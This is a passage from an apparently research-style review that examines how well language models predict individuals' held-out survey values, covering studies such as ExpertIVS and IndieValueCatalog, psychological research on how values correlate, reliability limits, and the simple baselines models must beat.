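With a complete profile, ExpertIVS matched 90.8% of the person's answers. With the relevant summary hidden, it matched 57.4%, compared with 52.1% for the list of statements.

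| Dimension | Profile covers it | Hidden, ExpertIVS | Hidden, list of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 98.7% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| Happiness and well-being | 94.6% | 69.4% | 63.0% |
| Religious values | 98.1% | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Ethical values and norms | 91.4% | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 87.8% | 65.0% | 62.6% |
| Science and technology | 84.4% | 59.7% | 54.5% |
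| Social capital, trust and membership | 92.7% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Political interest and participation | 83.6% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Political culture and regimes | 82.7% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| Migration | 97.4% | 47.5% | 39.8% |
| Corruption | 98.9% | 47.3% | 39.5% |
| Economic values | 78.5% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Postmaterialist index | 91.5% | 42.2% | 37.5% |

The first column of figures mainly measures how well a summary preserves the answers that went into it. The corruption category has the highest score in that column, but one of the lowest when its answers are hidden. So a high score for reproducing a person's known values doesn't show how well the model infers unknown ones.

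The 57.4% figure is hard to judge because the scoring is more lenient for some items than for others. On scales from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls on the same side as the person's answer, so a random guess on a four-step scale is right half the time instead of a quarter. They divide ten-point scales into low (1 to 4), neutral (5 and 6) and high (7 to 10). Most other items require an exact match. Differences between dimensions therefore partly reflect the types of question in each, and the 26-point gap between religion and the postmaterialist index does not necessarily mean that religion is easier to infer from other values.

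Wang and colleagues also don't report a baseline that always gives the most common answer. They report that accuracy was lower where people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.58 between accuracy and entropy across countries and dimensions. This pattern would appear whether a model guessed the most common answer in each country or made real inferences, since divided opinions are harder to predict by any method.

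The comparison with the list of statements avoids these problems, because both methods used the same survey answers and were tested on the same people and questions, with the same scoring rules. The 5.3-point gain suggests that a model makes better use of a person's other values when they are given as a summary rather than a list. Two further comparisons are weaker, because Wang and colleagues ran the other methods on only 60 of the 480 people and compared them with ExpertIVS's result for all 480. Joining the questions and answers together scored 53.0%, and turning them into a life story scored 54.5%.

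The gain was very uneven across countries:

| Country | List of statements | ExpertIVS | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 54.1% | 67.8% | +13.7 |
| Germany | 58.1% | 67.1% | +9.0 |
| Canada | 56.5% | 64.1% | +7.6 |
| United States | 50.6% | 61.7% | +11.1 |
| China | 57.6% | 58.9% | +1.3 |
| Egypt | 58.2% | 58.3% | +0.1 |
| Japan | 49.8% | 54.8% | +5.0 |
| India | 48.1% | 52.8% | +4.7 |
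| Brazil | 47.0% | 51.8% | +4.8 |
| Bolivia | 49.4% | 50.9% | +1.5 |
| Russia | 48.0% | 50.9% | +2.9 |
| Kenya | 48.3% | 49.3% | +1.0 |

The gain from structured summaries averages 10.4 points in Britain, Germany, Canada and the United States, and 2.7 in the other eight countries. Wang and colleagues suggest that the summaries help most where values are more pluralistic and conflicting. Gemini's training data may also include far more about how opinions correlate in those four countries. With 40 people per country, the smallest gains may be noise.

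### What was still visible in ExpertIVS?

Gains were largest for religion, corruption and migration, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method captures intrinsic associations among values. But for these dimensions, other summaries obviously contain related information. When the summary of religious values is missing, the demographic summary still gives the person's religious identity, and the science summary describes how they see technology and faith. The summary of ethical values has a field for moral judgments about property and corruption. The survey's item on having immigrants as neighbours comes under social values, so it can stay in the profile when the migration summary is removed.

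The list of statements contained the same leaked answers, so leakage alone doesn't explain why ExpertIVS did better. A summary may make such clues easier to find. The researchers could check this by also removing the related items from the other summaries and measuring how much of the gain remains.

They tested what happens without the demographic summary. Removing it lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 90.5% with a complete profile and from 57.4% to 54.8% with one dimension hidden, so demographic details help more when the direct evidence is missing. The breakdown by dimension is less reliable. For Kenya, removing demographics appears to lower accuracy on religion by 28 points and raise it on science by 27, which looks more like two swapped columns than a real effect.

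The remaining 54.8% may not come from values alone, because a profile without a demographic section can still reveal where the person lives, and therefore how people there usually answer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had the model predict demographic details from the value summaries. It did badly on age and education, but country was the easiest detail to recover, and its predictions for Germany were always correct.

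A more useful comparison would keep the demographics and remove all the values. The difference between that score and 57.4% would show how much the other 12 dimensions contribute, which is what a test of cross-value generalisation needs to measure. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar one on their own task, where GPT-4o scored 60.3% from demographics alone and 63.5% from 200 statements. If the proportions were similar in ExpertIVS, the person's other values would account for little of the 57.4%.

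### Giving a model one belief

An earlier experiment, in *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024), measured the contribution of a single known opinion. It used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements about the supernatural, religion, health, politics and conspiracy theories from "certainly false" to "certainly true". These are beliefs about facts, but the same design could easily be applied to values.

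Chuang and colleagues took their categories from an earlier factor analysis of the answers rather than from headings. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer in related ways. It produced nine groups, with the underlying factors constructed to be uncorrelated. From each group, the researchers chose the statement most strongly tied to it as a seed. They gave a model one respondent's demographic details and answer to one seed, then asked for that person's views on the other 55 statements.

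The table gives the average distance between the model's answers and the person's real ones, in points on the rating scale, so lower is better.

| Model | Demographics only | Plus a belief from another group | Plus a belief from the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.60 |

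A belief from the same group helped all four models, while one from another group made almost no difference to three of them and made Llama worse. The benefit also varied between groups. For ChatGPT, knowing whether someone believes in talking to the dead halved the error on other supernatural claims, from 2.58 to 1.26. Knowing their view on gun control reduced the error on other partisan issues only from 1.41 to 1.34.

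The models could have repeated the rating they were given, which would often work because people answer items within a group alike. To rule this out, Chuang and colleagues added a reversed version of the seed to the prompt, so there was no single rating to copy. For example, a person who thought it certainly true that strict gun laws go with fewer gun deaths also thought it certainly false that they go with more. Errors rose slightly, to 1.41 for ChatGPT and 1.71 for Llama, but stayed below the errors with demographics alone.

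Fine-tuning ChatGPT on the seed answers gave similar results for the two groups tested. On supernatural claims, the error was 1.29 after training on a seed from the same group and 2.31 after training on a seed from another group.

This result is weak evidence of a failure of cross-category inference, because Chuang and colleagues used categories that are close to independent in people. Even a perfect predictor would learn little about someone's view of the federal deficit from their view of ghosts. The result is still valuable as a check on the models, because a large improvement from an unrelated belief would have meant that something other than inference was at work.

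Survey headings have the opposite problem because they separate items that belong together, so the remaining categories leak information about the one held out. A good test of cross-value generalisation needs categories that differ in theme and wording but still have related answers among people.

Some of Chuang and colleagues' groups of statements happen to mix topics with no obvious connection. The group about psychic powers also includes statements on whether lightning can strike twice and whether food dropped on the floor for under five seconds can become contaminated. People who get the psychic statements wrong tend to get these wrong too. Separate scores for these statements would show whether the models had learned which beliefs people tend to hold together or only which topics are alike, but the study gives only an average for each group.

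### Predicting questions that nobody asked

No questionnaire can include everything, so survey researchers would find a model that could predict answers to the questions left out very useful. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tested this kind of prediction on the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. The revised version of the study covers 68,846 people and 3,699 questions, each reduced to two possible answers.

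Their system uses a language model, Alpaca-7B, only to turn the text of each question into a vector. The system also learns a vector for each respondent and one for each survey year, and a smaller network combines the three to estimate the probability that the person agrees. The respondent's vector comes from their answers to other questions, so unlike DVMap, this system can use a person's known opinions to predict unknown ones.

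Kim and Lee compared three kinds of missing answer. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no"; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.868 for answers that individual respondents had skipped and 0.862 for questions missing from a whole year of the survey but present in other years. It fell to 0.701 for questions the researchers had removed from the training data entirely.

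The drop is much steeper for estimates of public opinion. The system estimated the share of people who agreed to within five percentage points 91.9% of the time for skipped answers, 73.6% for questions missing from one year, and 17.5% for questions it had never seen. An AUC of 0.701 means that the system can predict to some extent who is more likely to agree, but its estimates of how many people agree are often poor.

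Even this tests new items in known categories. Kim and Lee removed about a tenth of the questions at random, so most related questions stayed in. They ran two checks for this problem. In one, they removed whole modules, the blocks of related questions that the survey adds or drops together. In the other, they removed up to 50 of the questions most correlated with the target. Performance barely changed, which they take as evidence that the system relies on broad patterns of belief.

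But both checks concern questions missing from particular years, so the system could still learn from the same question in other years, which is probably a better guide than any related question. Neither check was applied to questions that were missing altogether. Removing such a question's whole module as well would make a true category split, and the score would presumably be below 0.701.

Kim and Lee also prompted GPT-4o directly with a person's demographics and their answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target question. On never-asked questions, it was right 70.3% of the time, slightly more often than their own system at 67.2%. However, those ten questions can't be selected this way for a question that nobody has been asked, because calculating the correlations requires answers to the target question.

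### Moving to a different survey

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, held out an entire survey. They trained four models on their SubPOP dataset, which has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. The prompt names one trait of a group, such as its region, party or religion, and the model predicts how the group's answers divide among the options. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, known as OpinionQA, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

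For Llama-2-7B, training reduced the Wasserstein distance from the real answers from 0.173 to 0.106 on the Pew questions and from 0.206 to 0.121 on the General Social Survey. Two samples of real people differ by about 0.03, so training closed 47% of the gap it could close on the Pew questions and 49% on the General Social Survey. For the largest model, Llama-3-70B, it closed 41% and 50%. By this measure, changing the survey made the task no harder.

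These improvements are much larger than DVMap's on unseen values, probably in part because the training data had thousands of questions instead of 16. But the training and test sets overlap in theme. Both include a Pew poll about gender and leadership, and the test set has a poll on privacy and surveillance while the training set has one on Americans and their data. Suh and colleagues checked for duplicates by comparing text embeddings and inspecting the closest pairs by hand. They chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.87, above which they could catch every identical pair. Such a threshold finds repeated questions but leaves in different questions about the same issue.

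Some of the improvement may also have nothing to do with particular values. A quarter of the training data was enough for 72% to 78% of the total gain in the three models tested, which would make sense if the models quickly learned something general about surveys that helps with any question, such as how widely answers tend to spread. But when Suh and colleagues named different education groups in the prompt, the trained model's predictions differed between groups in roughly the way real answers do, while the untrained model's did not. The trained model had therefore also learned to use the group description. Since the prompt contained no answers to other survey questions, the test cannot show whether the model could infer one opinion from another.

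Holding out a survey also doesn't guarantee that the model has never seen its results. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) notes this about its own test of GPT-4o mini on a 2022 US survey. The model's training text ran to October 2023, so it may have included published summaries of the answers. Kim and Lee looked for signs of this by comparing survey years. Their language models were trained on text from no later than September 2021, and predictions were not significantly worse for the 2021 survey than for earlier ones. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised individual answers. It is weaker evidence against general knowledge of national attitudes, because many attitudes change slowly and older reports would still be a good guide.

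Models' poor results on never-asked questions give survey researchers a reason to keep interviewing people. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) proposes combining model predictions with interviews. The model predicts what it can of an answer from a person's background, and researchers use interviews to correct its errors. This can make estimates more precise without assuming that the model is unbiased, but researchers still have to ask people the new question.

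## How far does one human value predict another?

A model can predict a held-out value from a person's other values only if the held-out value is correlated with them across people. If it isn't, even a perfect reasoner could only guess from the person's background. Psychologists and political scientists have measured such correlations since the 1950s. They have found fairly strong ones among a few broad values but much weaker ones among opinions on particular issues, which many survey items ask about.

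### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across many situations. He distinguishes ten, and nine of them fall into four broad groups:

| Broad group | Values | Shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and new experience |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | The welfare of others and, for universalism, of nature |
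| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security | Order, self-restriction and resistance to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own success and status |

The tenth value, hedonism, has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. The groups form a circle in the order of the table, with the last next to the first. Neighbouring values have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself can get in the way of helping others.

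The circle can also be used to predict how values relate to other attitudes. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations should fall steadily from the first value to the second along both sides of the circle. In Schwartz's example, from a European survey of more than 35,000 people, those who valued conformity and tradition tended to disagree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, while those who valued universalism and hedonism tended to agree. A model given a person's rating of tradition could use this link to predict their answer about gay men and lesbians, even though the two questions share almost no wording.

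Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, measured how closely the four groups are related within countries, using 376 samples from 104 countries:

| Pair | Position on the circle | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness and conservation | Opposite | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | Opposite | −0.56 |
| Openness and self-transcendence | Neighbours | −0.41 |
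| Conservation and self-enhancement | Neighbours | −0.41 |
| Openness and self-enhancement | Neighbours | +0.09 |
| Conservation and self-transcendence | Neighbours | +0.08 |

These figures overstate how strongly the values are related. Because some people rate everything as important, Rudnev and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. After that, a person who scores high on one group of values has to score low on another. If four equally variable scores always add up to zero, their six correlations must average −0.33, whatever people's values are, and the six in the table average −0.32. Without the adjustment, almost all the correlations were positive, even between opposed values.

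The order of the pairs stayed similar, though, and the order is what Schwartz's theory predicts. For a model, "rates tradition highly" and "rates tradition above other things" are therefore different clues. Someone who rates tradition highly may even rate openness highly too.

The links also differ between countries. The correlation between conservation and self-transcendence ranged from −0.45 to +0.55 across the samples, so a model that learned it in one country could get the direction wrong in another. Neighbouring groups were more independent in richer countries. Schwartz reports support for the circle from 67 nations, but in a stricter test, *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) sorted 318 sets of correlations into eight clusters and found that only three fitted the circle well.

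### Countries and people

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel compared countries instead. They took each society's average answers to many questions and used factor analysis to find the main dimensions along which societies differ (Inglehart, 2007, *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values*).

The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, respect for authority and national pride, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, political participation and environmental protection. Postmaterialism, the preference for goals like free speech over goals like economic growth and order, is closely tied to the self-expression end. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second dimension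 as people's independence from kinship obligations in planning their lives.

Across the societies in Inglehart's table, survival values correlate at 0.83 with the belief that a woman has to have children to be fulfilled, and at 0.76 with not having recycled anything to protect the environment. The corresponding correlations between individuals can be far smaller, so the table may not support the link between environment and duty that DVMap's example relies on.

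The German and Egyptian answers on the environment and children show how much the correlation between country averages can differ from the correlation between individuals. With only two countries, the averages correlate perfectly, because any two points lie on a line. But if the answers are unrelated within each country, the correlation across individuals in the pooled data is only 0.14, and among Germans alone it is zero.

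### How loosely opinions hang together

Converse (1964) argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that most people's political opinions are only loosely connected. He called the ties between opinions "constraint" and distinguished two kinds. Static constraint is how well we can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one opinion would require the person to change another. A model can predict survey answers from static constraint alone, but a causal chain from one opinion to another implies dynamic constraint.

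Converse also distinguished knowing "what goes with what" from knowing why. He expected most Americans of his time to have picked up the idea that Communists are atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. A language model could likewise learn from text which opinions go together, and use that to predict them well, without learning why they do.

He compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of voters. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) similarly compared a group of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals with two online samples of the public.

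| Sample | Opinions in the same policy area | Opinions in different areas |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, 1958 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Candidates for Congress, 1958 | 0.53 domestic, 0.37 foreign | 0.25 |
| Public, first online sample (Coppock and Green) | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Public, second online sample (Coppock and Green) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Political and professional elite (Coppock and Green) | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The two studies used different coefficients and different questions, so the table is a poor measure of change since 1958. In both studies, though, opinions in different areas are nearly unrelated among the public and moderately related among elites. Some of the links look illogical. For example, Converse notes that Americans who wanted more government welfare services also tended to insist more on cutting taxes.

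If two yes-or-no questions each split the public evenly, knowing a person's answer to one raises a model's accuracy in predicting the other from 50% to 50% plus half the correlation. A correlation of 0.30 gives 65%, and one of 0.06 gives 53%. Combining several weakly correlated answers can improve the prediction. Ten answers that each correlate at 0.20 with the target answer, but not with one another, have a combined correlation with it of 0.63. Real answers do correlate with one another, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it is a good reason to give a model many of a person's answers instead of one.

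Coppock and Green summarise several replies from Converse's critics. Random error in survey answers makes opinions look less connected than they are. Opinions also seem to be more closely connected now than in the 1950s, although one study found this only among the most politically interested and active people, and the connections may be stronger outside the United States. But the public's opinions are still less connected than those of elites, and Freeder, Lenz and Turney estimated in 2019 that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have constrained opinions.

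Later researchers have mapped opinions as networks, linking beliefs that correlate. In *Belief Network Analysis* (2017), Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey applied this method to a US election survey from 2000 and found political identity at the centre. Across 44 demographic groups, the strength of the links varied, but political identity organised every network. If so, knowing that an American identifies as a conservative should usually help a model predict their other opinions more than knowing their view on a peripheral issue. Chuang and colleagues applied a similar idea when they gave each simulated respondent one belief from a group of related ones.

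### Changing one opinion to see whether others follow

Coppock and Green tested dynamic constraint in experiments where thousands of people read one of four newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on railways, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the financial industry, and all four criticised wasteful or intrusive government. One might therefore expect a reader persuaded by one piece to become more sceptical of government in the other areas too.

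Changes of opinion on one subject did not carry over to others. The pieces moved opinion on their own subjects by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the sample, and on the other subjects by between −0.02 and 0.01. When the samples were pooled, the average effect on other subjects was about 1% of the direct effect, and the 95% interval had an upper limit of 6%. This was true even of the elites, whose opinions were more closely correlated to begin with.

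Another experiment tested more closely related opinions. Some people read that employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. Others read the same statement about employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". The added words raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale but did not change answers on same-sex marriage or school prayer, even though answers to these questions correlated at 0.3 to 0.7. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the added words change which employers the question is about, so people could answer differently without changing their minds.

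In a third experiment, graphs convinced many more people (about 25 percentage points) that income inequality had grown, but hardly changed their views on whether the economic system is fair.

There are some exceptions. Coppock and Green cite a study by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also affected opinions on gay rights. Converse describes an experiment in which students answered a questionnaire with logically connected statements scattered through it. A week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections.

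A short article is also a small influence compared with years of experience, so these results don't rule out slower effects. But they show that one opinion can change without changing others correlated with it. Converse's explanation is largely social. People in similar positions have similar interests, and they pick up opinions in packages from parties, churches and movements. A model can learn these packages and predict well as long as they don't change. The American temperance movement, for instance, had important allies on the urban left before it came to seem a natural ally of the small-town right.

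### From caring about nature to feeling obliged

For the environment, there is a detailed theory of how a value might lead to an obligation. Paul Stern and colleagues proposed the value-belief-norm theory in 1999 to explain why people support the environmental movement. It has five steps:

1. The person values the welfare of others or of nature.
2. They believe that human activity can upset the balance of nature.
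3. They believe that environmental damage threatens something they value.
4. They believe that their own actions could reduce the threat.
5. They feel a personal obligation to act.

Stern and colleagues tested the theory in a survey of 420 Americans and found that it explained support for the movement better than rival theories did. This evidence is correlational, and most later tests have also been surveys. Surveys can show that people who hold one belief in the chain tend to hold the next, but not that the first belief caused the second.

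The link from values to beliefs about nature is partly a matter of definition if we use Schwartz's categories, because universalism already includes protecting nature. The links from beliefs about harm and responsibility to obligation are more informative, since two people can agree that something is harmful and disagree about whether they must do anything about it. The inequality experiment changed a comparable factual belief without much effect on people's judgment of fairness. That's only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that beliefs about harm automatically produce a sense of obligation.

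The two ends of such a chain may be only weakly related even if every link is real. In a linear chain with no other paths, the correlation between the ends is the product of the correlations along the way. Four links of 0.5 each give a correlation of about 0.06, and four links of 0.7 give about 0.24. Finding that a value barely predicts a distant obligation therefore doesn't refute the chain. Asking about the intermediate beliefs would be more informative.

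The survey item on having children is about what people in general owe society, whereas Stern's theory is about what people feel they themselves must do for the environment. The theory does not link the two. An environmentalist might reject a duty to have children because more people use more resources, or accept it because society needs a next generation.

In Schwartz's circle, concern for nature belongs to self-transcendence, and a duty to have children seems closest to conservation, which emphasizes tradition and social expectations. The correlation between these two groups ranged from −0.45 to +0.55, so we can't predict from the theory even whether the two values are positively or negatively related.

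Inglehart's table has no figure for the duty item. The 0.83 for a woman's fulfilment can't replace it, because that figure compares societies and its item is about what makes a woman's life complete, not what she owes society. The World Values Survey put the environment and duty questions to the same people, so a tester could calculate the correlation between their answers within each country. Without that correlation, nobody knows how much a model could gain by inferring one answer from the other.

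### Finding causes in a single survey

If the two answers turned out to correlate within Germany, we couldn't tell why from the correlation alone. Concern for the environment might make people see parenthood as a private choice, a belief in personal choice might make them more open to environmentalism, or a third factor such as education might produce both.

In six Western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than twelve to one among people aged 65 and over, but were outnumbered by them among the youngest adults. This could be because people become more materialist as they get older, or because the generations grew up under different conditions. Inglehart points out that data from a single point in time cannot separate these explanations. Surveys over the next three decades supported the second, because the younger generations did not become more materialist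 with age.

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring the direction of causes from data. With data from a single population, these methods can usually only narrow the possibilities to a set of causal diagrams that fit equally well. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow them further by comparing countries in the World Values Survey.

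Suppose hardship makes people more conservative, and two countries differ only in how common hardship is. The country with more hardship will have more conservatives, but the share of conservatives among people in hardship will be the same in both countries. The share of people in hardship among conservatives will differ. If conservatism caused hardship instead, and the countries differed only in how common conservatism was, the second share would be the same and the first would differ. The share that stays the same across countries therefore suggests which factor causes the other.

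This works only under strong assumptions. The survey questions have to measure the same underlying factors in the same way everywhere, and countries have to share most of their causal processes and differ in only a few. The model also assumes that there are no causal loops and no additional hidden cause behind the factors. These assumptions are easy to doubt. A country's religious history, for example, could affect its economy, families and values at once.

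Garg and colleagues used a model to find three underlying factors in 85,851 people's answers to 37 questions. They interpreted these as economic hardship, demographics (mainly age and marital status) and cultural conservatism. In the fitted model, hardship and demographics both influence conservatism, by amounts that vary considerably between countries, while hardship has almost no influence on demographics. Only cultural conservatism is a set of values, so the result concerns how circumstances shape values and provides no evidence that one value causes another.

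There is also no known correct answer to check it against. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that without their assumptions about how countries differ, the causal diagram would be "completely arbitrary". On artificial data, where they knew the truth, the method was wrong about 26% of the time on whether a given factor's causal process had changed in a given population. When they removed one of the constraints, the model predicted the data slightly better, but this error rose to 55%. Better prediction can thus go with a worse account of the causes. (*Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) describes causal graphs of language models' own values, built from the models' questionnaire answers.)

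### The limit set by inconsistent answers

People do not always give the same answer twice, and no model can predict the part of an answer that is random. Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side from one time to the next, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

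Real changes of mind don't seem to explain most of this inconsistency. If opinions had drifted gradually, people's latest answers should have been closer to their answers from two years earlier than to those from four years earlier, but both predicted the latest answers equally well. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered more or less at random. Other researchers attribute more of the inconsistency to errors in measuring real opinions.

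The two explanations imply different limits for a model. Take a question with two evenly matched sides:

- If 30% of people have firm opinions and the other 70% answer at random, 65% will give the same answer twice. A model that knew everything about these people would still predict only 65% of their answers.
- If everybody has an opinion but gives the wrong answer 23% of the time, about 65% will again give the same answer twice. Here a perfect model would be right 77% of the time.

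A mixture of the two gives a limit in between. That limit would be higher if some people actually changed their minds between interviews, because part of the inconsistency would then be predictable.

Inconsistency also weakens the correlation between two opinions:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Reliability here is the correlation between two answers to the same question when the underlying opinion has not changed. If the two answers agree 65% of the time on an evenly split question, reliability is 0.30. If two questions both have this reliability, opinions with a true correlation of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.15. Unreliable answers may therefore explain part of the weak constraint in surveys.

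These figures are for policy questions in the 1950s, and the limit may be higher for other items. In Converse's data, party loyalty was much more stable than any policy opinion, and Inglehart argues that people's basic values change relatively little in adulthood. The World Values Survey generally interviews new people in each wave, so researchers can't use it to measure how consistently the same person would answer. Scores such as ExpertIVS's 57.4% on hidden dimensions are therefore hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much of the remaining 42.6% a better model could predict. Researchers could find out by interviewing some of the same people again after a few weeks. That would leave little time for opinions to change, although some people might remember their first answers.

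## Which simple predictors must a model beat?

Inconsistent answers limit how high a model can score, and simple predictors show how high a score can get without any inference from values. For example, ExpertIVS scored 57.4% on hidden headings. That would be a good result if always giving the most common answer scored 40% on the same questions, but a poor one if it scored 60%.

### What each baseline rules out

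Random choice uses only the number of options, so beating it shows very little. The untrained model with no information about the person is a stricter baseline. It usually does better than chance because it has learned which answers are common. The gap between its score and the full model's shows how much the training or the information about the person added.

Several baselines learn from other people's answers to the tested item. The simplest always predicts the most common answer, either worldwide or in the person's country. The national version matters for items like the duty to have children, on which Egypt and Germany differ, because a model could beat the worldwide version using only the person's nationality. A regression on demographics learns how answers vary with age, education and other traits. The similar-respondents baseline finds people who gave many of the same answers as the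 person and predicts the answer they gave to the tested item.

Two other baselines use the wording of the questions. One finds the item whose text is most similar to the tested item and copies its answer pattern. The other, a bag-of-words predictor, counts the words in each question, ignoring their order, and learns which words go with which answers. It can also use demographic traits. If it had trained on DVMap's item about trust in acquaintances, it would probably predict trust in strangers too.

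| Baseline | What a model shows by beating it | Needs answers to the tested item? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | It is not guessing blindly | No |
| Untrained model, no information about the person | Training or information about the person helped | No |
| Nearest item by wording | It does more than copy from a similar question | No |
| Bag of words | It does more than associate words with answers | No |
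| Commonest answer, worldwide or by country | It knows more than what is usual | Yes |
| Regression on demographics | It gets more out of the profile, or uses something else | Yes |
| Similar respondents | It combines a person's answers better than simple matching does | Yes |

### IndieValueCatalog's baselines

Jiang and colleagues scored several of these baselines on the same 800 people as their language models. They scored each question in two versions, one covering only which side a person is on, such as satisfied or dissatisfied, and the other also covering how strongly. The combined score is the average of the two.

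| Predictor | Side only | Side and strength | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% | 50.5% |
| Commonest answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Similar respondents, from 1,600 people | 70.4% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
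| Similar respondents, from about 92,000 people | 73.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% |
| Best trained model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 74.7% | 60.6% | 67.7% |

On the side-only version, a rule that ignores the person and always gives the world's most common answer scores 65.0%. The rule needs only the survey's totals, but none of the ten untrained models that Jiang and colleagues tested matched it. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7%. GPT-4o improved when given 200 statements, which suggests that it could use a person's values, but it still scored lower than the rule.

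The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, which, unlike the rule, had no access to other people's answers to the tested questions. The trained model had access to them, so its 67.7% has to be compared with baselines that did too.

The strongest of those is the similar-respondents baseline. For each person, it counts how many of the 200 known answers each of the other respondents shares, picks the 24 people with the most matches, and predicts the most common answer among them. Jiang and colleagues chose 24 because it scored best, but any number from 10 to 35 gives between 66.1% and 66.6%. The baseline does not use the text of the questions, yet it comes within 1.1 points of the best trained model.

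The baseline searches about 92,000 respondents, though, while the model trained on 1,600 per question. With a pool of 1,600 people, the baseline falls to 62.4% and the model's lead grows to 5.3 points. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that language models learn more from each respondent. That is plausible, but the model may have trained on many more than 1,600 people in total, because the training procedure samples people separately for each of the 253 questions.

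### Do newer models do better?

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on 16 World Values Survey questions. The models received each respondent's age group, sex, education, country, and urban or rural residence. The main baseline was a lookup table built from a separate half of the respondents. It gave the most common answer among people with the same country, education and age group, or the most common answer in the country if fewer than 20 people matched.

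The lookup table was right 38.8% of the time. When the models gave a single answer, Llama-3.3-70B did best at 24.9%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 23.6%. Asking for a probability for each option raised Sonnet's score to 27.7%. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the best model tied with the lookup table at 58.9%, and a logistic regression on demographics scored 62.2%.

Exact matching makes the gap on the World Values Survey look larger than it is, because 11 of the 16 questions have ten-point scales and near misses count as wrong. The best model was off by an average of 1.83 points and the baseline by 1.74. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family, so today's strongest models may come closer to the baseline. But these four models could have scored higher if they had known the national totals and used nothing else.

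Part of the problem was that the models relied too much on the profile. Among real respondents, views on whether government or individuals should provide for people differed by less than five percentage points across education levels. In Sonnet's answers, they differed by 74 points. A model that uses demographics heavily can therefore predict less accurately than a simple rule that gives them the right weight.

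Giving a model a person's other answers seems to help more. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey held after Taiwan's 2024 elections. The models received each person's demographics and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 46.6% |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% |
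| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, demographics and other answers | 58.3% |

A random forest combines many decision trees and, like the regression, learns from other people's answers to the tested questions. Its score shows that a person's other answers contained useful information that their demographics did not. Qwen captured just under half of the available gain without training on this survey. However, the prompt included the population's overall answers, so the models started with much of the information used by the most-common-answer rule. Each tested question also had a related one among the 28, so this is a test of new questions in familiar categories.

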